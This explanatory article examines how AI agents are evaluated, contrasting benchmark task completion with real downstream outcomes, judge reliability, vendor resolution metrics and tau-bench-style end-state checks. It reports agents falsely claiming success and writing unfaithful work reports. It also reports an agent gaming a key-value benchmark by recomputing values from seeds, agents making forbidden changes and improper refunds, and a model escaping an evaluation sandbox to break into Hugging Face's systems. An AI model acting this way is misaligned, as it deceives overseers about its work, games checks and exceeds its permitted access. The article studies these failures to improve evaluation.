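# Evaluating AI agents by their real-world outcomes

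## What task completion measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It edits files, changes records or sends messages, checks the result, and picks its next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customer-service requests and operate websites, and researchers have begun to let them control robots. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with a system counting as more of an agent when its environment and goals are more complex, when people supervise it less, and when it relies more on tools and its own planning.

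Developers usually measure how good an agent is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking each one. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with set inputs and criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Because agents behave differently from run to run, developers run several trials of each task. Each trial is marked by a grader, which can be a piece of code, another AI model that compares the work with a list of criteria, or a person. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent gets a real problem report from a public Python project. The grader then runs the project's tests, and the agent passes if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

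Task completion is a grader's verdict, made when the agent stops, on whether the agent did what the task required. The best graders check the end state, meaning the condition of the files, records or accounts at that moment. Anthropic's engineers call the end state the "outcome", which can be confusing because the person who set the task usually wants something that comes later. For example, a customer wants a billing problem to stay solved. That later effect is the downstream outcome, and a benchmark normally ends before it could happen.

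### Five questions about one piece of work

After an agent reports that it has finished a task, evaluators still have to answer several questions to determine whether it did any good, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

1. Did the agent say it was done? An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", and that sentence is all the evidence this question needs.
2. Is the end state right? Someone has to look in the airline's database for the reservation.
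3. Did the recipient accept the work? People reject work that is correct by the grader's lights, as when the maintainers of a software project turn down code that passes its tests.
4. Did the intended effect occur, and did it last? The traveller wanted to be on the plane.
5. Did the agent cause it? The traveller might have booked the same seat without help.

Government auditors made similar distinctions long before such agents existed. *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011), a glossary from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), separates a programme's activities from its outputs (the products and services it delivers) and its outcomes (the results of those products and services). In these terms, a benchmark score measures outputs. The glossary uses "impact evaluation" only for studies that compare outcomes with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme,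 and GAO's update, *Program Evaluation* (2021), keeps that definition.

In an invented example, a company gives an agent 1,000 support requests, and the agent reports 900 of them done. The company checks its database and finds the correct records for 820. It never asks the customers whether they accept the result. After 30 days, 700 of the 1,000 problems are still settled. In a comparable group of 1,000 requests that the company handled without the agent, 660 stayed settled over the same period, so the agent added 40 settled problems.

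So 90%, 82%, 70% and 4% are all correct measures of how well the agent did, but a manager who takes the 82% for the agent's contribution overstates it about twentyfold. The 40 is a net figure, so the agent may have settled 60 problems that would otherwise have dragged on and spoiled 20 that the old process would have handled. Its meaning also depends on what the agent is compared with, since settling 40 more problems than a trained support team is more impressive than settling 40 more than would be settled if nobody answered. The figure is valid only if the two groups were alike, which the company can best arrange by assigning requests at random. Two agents can also rank differently on different measures. An agent that receives only easy requests, which customers would sort out for themselves within a week, could get nearly every record right and add nothing.

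### How far an agent's own report can be trusted

The easiest of these measures to collect is the agent's own report of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such reports with the end state in 9,876 runs of eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI model plays the customer and a program checks the final state. Among the 1,730 failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success at the end in 45% of the airline cases, 47% of the retail cases, and 3% of the telecom support cases, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suspects that the independent check suppresses false claims, but one such setting is not enough to establish this.

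These percentages are shares of failed runs. False successes made up a smaller share of all runs, 616 of 9,876, or about 6%. The choice of denominator also matters for the invented company. If all 820 correct records are among the agent's 900 reports of success, then 91% of those reports are true, but the agent still reported 80 of its 180 failures, or 44%, as successes.

The choice of denominator may also account for part of an apparent conflict between two recent robot studies. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex claimed completion at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes. The failure was often visible in images the agent had already received, since a fresh AI judge given only the final ones recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. *CodeActionBench* (2026) instead reports how many success claims were correct, which was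 54 of 55 for its best agent and 30 of 34 for another. An agent that seldom fails can do well on this measure even if it claims success in most of its failed episodes.

Reports from ordinary software work are less clean than that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In one case, from a separate set in which users had challenged the agent, the agent added code to create missing database tables and wrote that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of the instructions began with one. Sometimes, though,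 a report contains a false claim even when the work is sound.

### The key-value store that stopped storing values

Checking the end state catches the missing tables, but it did not catch a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described at this year's AI Conference. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts his description. The original account is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote.

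A key-value store is a simple database in which a program saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. Liu and colleagues built a system of AI agents that writes such a store from scratch, tests it, and repeatedly revises it for speed. They picked key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to check. A read must return the bytes that the last write stored under that key. They thought this rule was simple enough that an agent could not get away with fake optimizations.

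After about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. The benchmark used a formula to generate each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. The recomputed bytes matched, so the program passed the correctness checks, and the whole workload fitted in memory because the full values weren't stored. In a sample specification in the paper, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would take 4, within the memory budget of 8. A human reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code, and discovered a pseudo-random number generator in the part that was supposed to fetch stored data. The program would not have been able to return a customer's real data, which no formula generates.

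Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, another paper with Stoica among its authors, use the case to separate two gaps. In their notation an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the set of written requirements, which stands in for I, what the people concerned actually want. M is a model of the environment, meaning the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run, and it stands in for W, the real world. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W. Nobody had written down that the key-value store must keep whatever values its users supply, which is a requirement gap. The test values were predictable, unlike real ones, which is a model gap. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this particular program, but the written requirements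 would still have been incomplete.

More testing helps with a more ordinary fault, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap. The evaluator passes a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests cover too few cases. A formal proof can close that gap but not the other two, since it only shows that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that those two are closed. People often learn what they want by seeing what they get. Their example is a manager who realizes only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval.

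Both gaps are old problems in engineering. Human engineers often fill them with common sense, but agents do so less reliably. *TiGanEval*, the benchmark in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), leaves part of what the user needs out of the instructions but makes it discoverable in the project. Leading models broadly failed to work it out, even with a planning stage or feedback about consequences, and most failures came from mishandling evidence in the project. Visible tests can also push agents in the wrong direction. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that the tests act as a reward when passing them ends the work, and that far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification.

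The same two gaps could explain why, in the invented company, at least 120 requests with correct records did not stay settled. The task may have been to issue one refund when the customer wanted the monthly charge to stop, or the payment service in the test environment may have accepted every card when the real one rejects expired cards. But neither gap is related to the 660, because even with perfect requirements and a perfect model of the world, the company would not know how many customers would have been fine without the agent.

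Graders can also fail an agent that did the task well. Anthropic's engineers describe a tau2-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. On CORE-Bench, the same model initially scored 42%. A researcher then found faults in the grading and the tasks, and the model scored 95% once those were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive setup.

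### The case for task completion

Despite these limits, replacing task completion with direct measures of downstream outcomes would be a mistake, for reasons beyond convenience.

The first advantages of measuring task completion are speed and low cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or under two dollars a run. Running them in parallel on hundreds of machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. An A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to two versions of a product, takes days or weeks, according to Anthropic, and requires enough users. Benchmark runs can still be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and *EarlyEval* (2026) cites more than $2,200 for a single pass of an expensive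 model over one benchmark. These costs add up for a team that repeats such runs dozens of times, but the team doesn't have to wait 30 days for customers to come back before it gets a result.

Developers can also reset a benchmark's environment and give the agent the identical task again, which a company cannot do with a real customer's problem. Repeating the task shows how consistent the agent is. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

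Test environments are also safer than live systems. An agent that deletes the wrong records in a test environment harms nobody, and some conditions, such as large outages or security breaches, are too risky to try on a live system. That safety depends on the test environment being sealed. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from one during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the benchmark's answers.

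The strongest argument for measuring task completion is that it makes it easy to tell what the agent caused. In a well-isolated benchmark, nothing else acts on the database, so if a record was wrong at the start and is right at the end, the agent corrected it. Downstream outcomes also depend on everything else that happens in a month, such as a price rise, a courier strike or a customer losing the same card again. They are noisy as well. With 1,000 requests in each group, the invented company's estimate of 40 has a 95% margin of error of about 41 either way, so the company could not rule out that its agent had added nothing. When a benchmark score drops, by contrast, developers can open the record of the run and look for the step that went wrong.

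Koch and Wellbrock (2026) write in *Beyond Task Success* that success at the endpoint "remains necessary, but it is no longer enough". The loophole in the airline policy shows that it isn't always necessary, but few filters before release work better. For some tasks, success at the endpoint is enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people want only the correct sum for every pair of inputs, the requirements can state exactly that, the model can include every pair, and a pass means they have what they wanted. If they also care how much power the circuit draws, they can't tell from a pass whether they have what they wanted.

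## Defining the outcome, the time window and the comparison

A company whose agent handles billing problems has to decide for itself what counts as a good result. It should decide before the results come in, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever definition makes the agent look best.

### Six decisions

The company first has to choose whose outcome counts. A customer who reports a wrong charge wants it removed for good, while the company may mainly want fewer calls and lower costs. Correcting the charge usually serves both, but the company also gets fewer calls when a customer gives up with the charge still in place.

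The evaluator next chooses the event that shows the outcome. The customer might write "thanks, that helped", never write again, or receive a correct bill the following month. Silence is the easiest to record but the weakest evidence, since satisfied and frustrated customers can both go silent. The correct bill is closest to what the customer wanted.

The company also has to decide what to count. One customer problem can span twenty messages and three conversations. Counting messages helps developers find where the agent goes wrong, but the customer cares about the problem as a whole. Some effects, such as a change in the number of calls that reach staff, show up only across the company.

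The lag is the time between the agent's action and when its outcome can be observed. The observation window, the fixed period during which the company counts the outcome, has to be longer than the lag. If a refund takes five business days, for example, a one-day window is too short. But a longer window delays the evaluation and gives unrelated events, such as a new billing error, more time to affect the outcome. When the outcome takes months, as with a contract renewal, evaluators may have to predict it from earlier signs.

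The right comparison is whatever the company would do without the agent. If it would use its human support team, it has to score the team's cases the same way as the agent's. For example, it should count a customer as having come back whether they phone after talking to an employee or after a chat with the agent.

An agent could settle more billing problems by refunding everyone who complains. Companies can catch this kind of harm with guardrail metrics, which measure harms that must not worsen while the main metric improves.

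For the invented company, these decisions might produce the following definition:

> A customer's billing problem is settled if, 30 days after the first report, the account shows the right charges and the customer has not raised the problem again through any channel after the first conversation. Every customer who reports a billing problem counts once, including those who leave halfway. The agent's contribution is the percentage of its customers whose problems are settled, minus the same percentage for customers the company randomly assigned to its support team. Mistaken refunds, formal complaints and staff hours spent on corrections must stay within limits set in advance.

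Someone still has to judge what the right charges are, and staff could do this by checking a random sample of accounts without knowing who had handled them. Researchers who follow agent-written code after a project accepts it face much the same decisions.

### How the window and the unit change the score

Suppose each of the company's 1,000 requests came from a different customer. As before, 700 problems are settled after one conversation each and stay settled. Another 60 customers give up after one conversation, with the wrong charge still on their bills. Another 100 return to the same conversation within 24 hours because the answer did not work. The remaining 140 leave quietly, discover days later that nothing has changed, and start a new conversation. Each of these 140 customers has three conversations within the 30 days and goes quiet at the end of each one, so the 1,000 customers have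 1,280 conversations in total.

| What counts as a success | After 24 hours | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation to which the customer has not returned | 92% (1,180 of 1,280) | 92% (1,180 of 1,280) |
| A customer who has not come back through any channel | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 76% (760 of 1,000) |
| A customer who has not come back and whose charges are right | Too early to tell | 70% (700 of 1,000) |

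A longer window doesn't change the first row, because the 140 dissatisfied customers return by opening new conversations. Each fruitless conversation counts as another success, so the score would have risen to 94% if those customers had needed five conversations instead of three. The difference between 76% and 70% comes from the 60 customers who gave up. The company will miss them, however long the window, if it only waits for a message.

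A manager who compares the agent's 92% with the comparison group's 66%, which counts settled problems, would report an advantage of 26 percentage points instead of 4.

### How vendors define a resolved case

Some companies that sell support agents charge for each resolved case, so they have to define "resolved". Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin. Its billing help page, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "That helped", and assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

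A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as an assumed resolution, and Intercom charges for it unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, or Fin's last message was a question that the customer never answered. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, even in another billing period. But a customer who asks for a person can still count as resolved if the client has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without giving it.

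Even Intercom has misstated the rule. The company said at an event that it would not charge if a human colleague replied after Fin, then corrected this in its reply to a forum complaint by bosbeest, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

Zendesk, another vendor, adds a check. If the customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours, a language model evaluates whether the conversation resolved the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges for the conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", while the others are "contained resolutions" and are free. This should catch some of the customers who give up, such as those who got an evasive answer. But the model evaluates only the text of the conversation, so a polite and false promise of a refund could pass. On its marketing site, Zendesk criticizes other vendors for counting a case as resolved when a customer who asks about a refund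 hears only that refunds take five to seven business days, but its own 72-hour window would also close before that refund was due.

The check matters less for the figure on managers' dashboards. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the "automated resolution rate" used to be the share of all conversations that ended in a verified resolution. Since 18 May 2026, it has also included contained resolutions. For a client with 550 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the rate would rise from 55% to 70% without any change in the agent. Zendesk told clients that their rates might rise. It also reclassified up to two years of past conversations, so clients might not see a jump in their charts.

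SparrowDesk waits 24 hours and then charges whether the customer said thanks or just stopped replying. It would charge for all 60 of the hypothetical customers who gave up. Intercom would too, unless Fin detected their frustration. Zendesk would charge only for the conversations that its model classified as resolved, but all 60 would still raise its new resolution rate. None of the 60 counts as settled under the 30-day definition.

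Vendors also count conversations, so a customer who starts again with the same problem can be counted more than once. An older Zendesk help article, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, states that one person's visits through several channels or devices count as separate interactions. At Intercom's price, the invented company could pay about $1,168 for 1,180 resolutions, or $1.67 for each of the 700 problems that stayed settled.

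These definitions are reasonable as billing rules, because a vendor often cannot see its client's billing records and neither side wants to wait a month for an invoice. But the resulting invoice does not measure what the agent achieved.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The payments company Klarna (2024) reported that its AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month of worldwide use, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

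The fall in repeat inquiries is the closest of these to a downstream outcome, but Klarna specified neither a time window nor a comparison group. After one month, hardly any of the conversations could have had 30 days of follow-up. Two other figures in the announcement, "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents" and a $40 million improvement in profit, were a conversion of workload into jobs and an estimate for the year ahead, so neither measured an outcome. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's apparent success was already changing how Klarna hired.

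In May 2025 Klarna said that it was hiring customer service staff again and wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. A spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, repeat issues had dropped 25%, and response times had improved by 82%. The fall from 11 minutes to 2 in the first month's results is also 82%, so the spokesperson may have been restating those results. Neither set of figures is enough to work out how many customers' problems stayed solved.

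Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs, which it had announced in July 2025. Its voice bot had gone live on the customer inquiry line in June, according to the union quoted in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot handled identity and balance checks and had reportedly cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*.

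Even if that number was right, it would not have been enough by itself to justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours in total, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each call lasted 51 minutes. If staff spent only half their hours on the phone, each call would still have to last about 26 minutes, which is long for a call to check a balance.

Staff also disputed the number. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant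 business considerations". According to the union, the bank also admitted more specifically that managers had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

Both sides could have been right about the calls, because the bot may have kept 2,000 calls a week away from staff while something else added 3,000. The bank needed to know how many calls there would have been without the bot to judge its effect, but the decision about jobs depended on how many calls would reach staff over the following months, whatever the cause. A few weeks of data on the bot were not enough to predict that number, even if they were enough to judge the bot.

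The bank has since introduced a new service platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million conversations a month. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that the bank says the platform is already resolving more enquiries end to end. How much this matters to customers depends on what the bank counts as resolved and on what would have happened to the same enquiries under the old systems.

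### Eleven "outcome-oriented" metrics

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven metrics meant to suit any kind of task. Most of them describe how the agent works, including its speed, choice of tools, use of computing resources, recovery from errors and how often people have to step in. "Goal Completion Rate" could measure a downstream outcome if the people who set the task defined the goal that way, but the paper's example is the share of healthcare claim reviews that an agent completes correctly, which is task completion. "Outcome Alignment Score" is the average mark that evaluators give the agent's output.

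Only one of the eleven requires a later result:

Business Impact Efficiency = business KPI value / total agent operational cost

For customer service, AlShikh and colleagues use the improvement in the resolution rate as the key performance indicator (KPI), a number that a business tracks, and value each percentage point at $500. They do not say how to define a resolution, how long to wait, or what the improvement is relative to, so a company would still have to make most of the six decisions itself. The ratio also does not reflect scale. In their example, an agent that saves $15,000 for $300 of computing scores 50, and so would an agent that saved $50 for $1.

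AlShikh and colleagues tested the framework on simulated results rather than working agents. They assigned average performance levels to four types of agent, based on earlier literature and expert advice, and then generated 3,000 task results at random around those levels. They also simulated the human ratings, and they acknowledge that the framework needs validation with real agents and evaluators. They report that a "hybrid" agent had the highest average Business Impact Efficiency, but in their table it averages 35.8 across the five fields, compared with 36.1 for an agent that relied more on tools.

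A deeper problem is that the simulation assumes that completing more tasks produces proportionally more value, which a measure of downstream outcomes is supposed to test. In marketing, the increase in the conversion rate (the share of potential customers who buy) is exactly 0.12 times the goal completion rate for all four agents. In the other fields, the simulated business result is also nearly proportional to completion.

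## Checking whether the agent's action took effect

The invented company checked its database because a customer cannot receive a refund that the agent never issued. Staff can check a sample of cases by hand, but developers who compare agents over thousands of runs need a program to do it. Many of them use tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, or its successor, tau2-bench.

### How tau-bench grades a conversation

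Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A task then runs like this:

1. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
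2. The agent talks to the customer, consults the policy, and uses the tools to look up or change records. The customer sees only the agent's messages.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this task, the only change should be the return of the water bottle.
4. The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

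The agent passes only if the final database and the facts it gives the customer are both correct. It can look things up in any order and word its messages in any way. For this to be fair, each task must have exactly one correct final database, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with an older model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

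Tau2-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent may have to talk the customer through a repair instead of making it. Sierra, the AI company behind both benchmarks, builds these tasks from small steps such as switching on mobile data. Every completed task changes the simulated system in a way that a program can check.

Yao and colleagues warned that an agent might pass without having done the task properly. For example, an agent that processes the return of a water bottle without getting the confirmation the policy requires has broken the rules, but it still passes because the final database is correct.

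### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent that gets a refund right once may get the next one wrong, even when the request is the same. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

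where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and a company wants to know how often four runs in a row would succeed. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 70/210, or 33%, although the agent succeeds 80% of the time in single runs.

Raising 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but that shortcut gives too high a figure on average. The 80% is an estimate from only ten runs, and after taking the fourth power, an overestimate raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

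Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same ten runs, pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. This measure makes sense for a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not for a customer whose booking the agent cancelled by mistake, who gets no benefit from the other three runs.

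In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### When a model judges the transcript

Companies that handle real requests have no correct final database to compare with, so many ask a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether such decisions match tau2-bench's own scoring.

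Im ran two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, with and without extra safeguards, for 2,160 episodes in total. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and tool calls. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

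In one episode, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancelled it even though the policy did not allow this. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes by hand without seeing any grader's verdict. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, even when Im added the policy to its instructions. The benchmark's scoring marked all 11 as failures. It also agreed with the human labels more often on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, in an estimated 82% of episodes compared with 58% for the judge.

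Im found 60 forbidden changes in the 540 episodes without safeguards, an estimated rate of 11.1%, using a simple rule that flags any change in a task that called for none. Of these, 58 were in the 300 airline episodes and 2 in the 240 retail ones, probably because more of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse. The 11 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents make forbidden changes, because Im chose the 120 episodes partly for disagreements among the graders.

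Im also gave the 120 labelled episodes to stronger judges, this time with complete transcripts. Under the rule in the table, an agent also fails if it makes no change when the task required one.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 10 | 3 |
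| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but largely because it marked most episodes as failures, including 40 of the 55 in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A company that relied on it would see a poor score whether its agent was good or bad.

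Im counted an episode among the 11 cases only if it contained a change that the task had not called for, which makes the simple rule's perfect record on them less impressive. The rule also ignores what the change was. It missed 25 episodes in which the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

Im suggests that companies could apply the rule to live requests by specifying, for each type of request, whether the agent should change anything. That works for an address change, but the right answer for a cancellation depends on the fare and the reason, so the company would have to write much of its policy into the check.

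All the judges came from one vendor, the agents were models from April 2025, and one of the two labellers was the study's author, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Judges do better when they know what the result should have been. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), judges compared each run with a scenario description that included the expected final state, and they agreed with people more than 90% of the time. Most live requests don't come with such a description.

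Judging whether the agent had followed the policy was hard for both the graders and the human labellers. None of the four graders in Im's main comparison beat a rule that answers "compliant" every time. The two human labellers agreed on only 74% of episodes, even after meeting to agree on what the question meant.

### ThinkingBox and CRMAgentBench

Two newer benchmarks apply end-state checks to a wider range of office work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and tells the traveller it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The traveller finds out at check-in.

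ThinkingBox starts every run from the same records, in a separate copy of the system, so one run cannot affect another. The simulated traveller gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the correct one, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is marked as solved. A judge model checks only whether the agent told the traveller that the room was subject to availability, which the database cannot show. The version documented in Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* counts infrastructure failures separately, so a crashed server does not lower the agent's score.

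The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but solved only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

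Two models with almost the same average success rate can differ even more in how consistently they solve each task. In Microsoft's earlier results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of single runs. Claude solved 13.8% of the tasks in all 20 runs and 70.0% in at least one, while Kimi solved 3.2% in all 20 and 84.2% in at least one. A company could give Claude the tasks it always solves and keep the rest for its staff. It could give Kimi very few tasks on that basis, but Kimi could be the better choice if a program can check each attempt and undo the bad ones.

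Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, built a similar benchmark called CRMAgentBench. According to Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an agent passes only if it leaves the records correct, uses the right tools with the right details, changes nothing else, and avoids every forbidden tool. An agent that refunds the correct invoice but also alters another customer's record fails.

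The two designs differ in how much of the agent's process they check. Microsoft's engineers advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent might reasonably read the support ticket first or skip a lookup it doesn't need. CRMAgentBench checks the sequence in some tasks. In one, the agent has to find a marketing campaign's ID before it retrieves the campaign's results, and checking the order stops it from guessing the ID. This is a good reason to check the order, but the same check would penalize competent agents in a task that can be done in several ways.

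Banerjee reports that leading models scored close to 100% on earlier versions of CRMAgentBench, so Salesforce added harder tasks that withhold information or call for a refusal. The strongest model scored 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones.

### How end-state checks go wrong

An agent can pass some of these checks without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket when the policy forbids it. The correct final database for these tasks is the original one, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The gap widens on pass^k, which measures consistency, because the empty-reply agent scores 38% for every k while the GPT-4o agent's score falls as k rises.

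Searching the agent's messages for facts has a similar weakness. In another 2% of the airline tasks, an agent could pass by sending the customer the entire database, because it would include the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether an agent can do a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and whether a pass means that the agent did the task. They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found seven with flaws on the first criterion and seven with flaws on the second. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

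For end-state checks, the checklist requires developers to accept every state a successful agent could produce, check records the agent should have left alone, and make the correct state too complex to reach by a trivial change. It also calls for suitable baselines, and an agent that does nothing is an obvious one.

Checks can also fail good work, as tau2-bench's grader did when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Often the cause is more ordinary. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks that don't specify where a file belongs, although the grader looks for it in one particular place. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke because real websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section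 by 28 percentage points.

Some harm leaves no trace in the records that the grader compares. Tau-bench compares the entire database, so it would detect that the agent cancelled the wrong customer's order, but not that it read out another customer's address or promised compensation that the company never pays. ThinkingBox addresses a little of this problem with 30 tasks that also check the final reply for things like confidentiality and required warnings. To detect such harms, a developer has to anticipate each one and work out where it would show up.

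### Reading the run logs

A run log records everything the agent received, did and produced, including its tool calls and any error messages. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs from 13 models to examine tau-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two judge models then read the logs of failed runs and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

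They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, including a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed only the price. Without the faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These figures imply that the agents averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so dropping those tasks, which made up half the benchmark, nearly doubled the score. The true figure could be below 40%, because the judges looked only for runs that the benchmark had wrongly failed. They would have missed any that it had wrongly passed, such as a run in which the agent left the database alone because it was confused.

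Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

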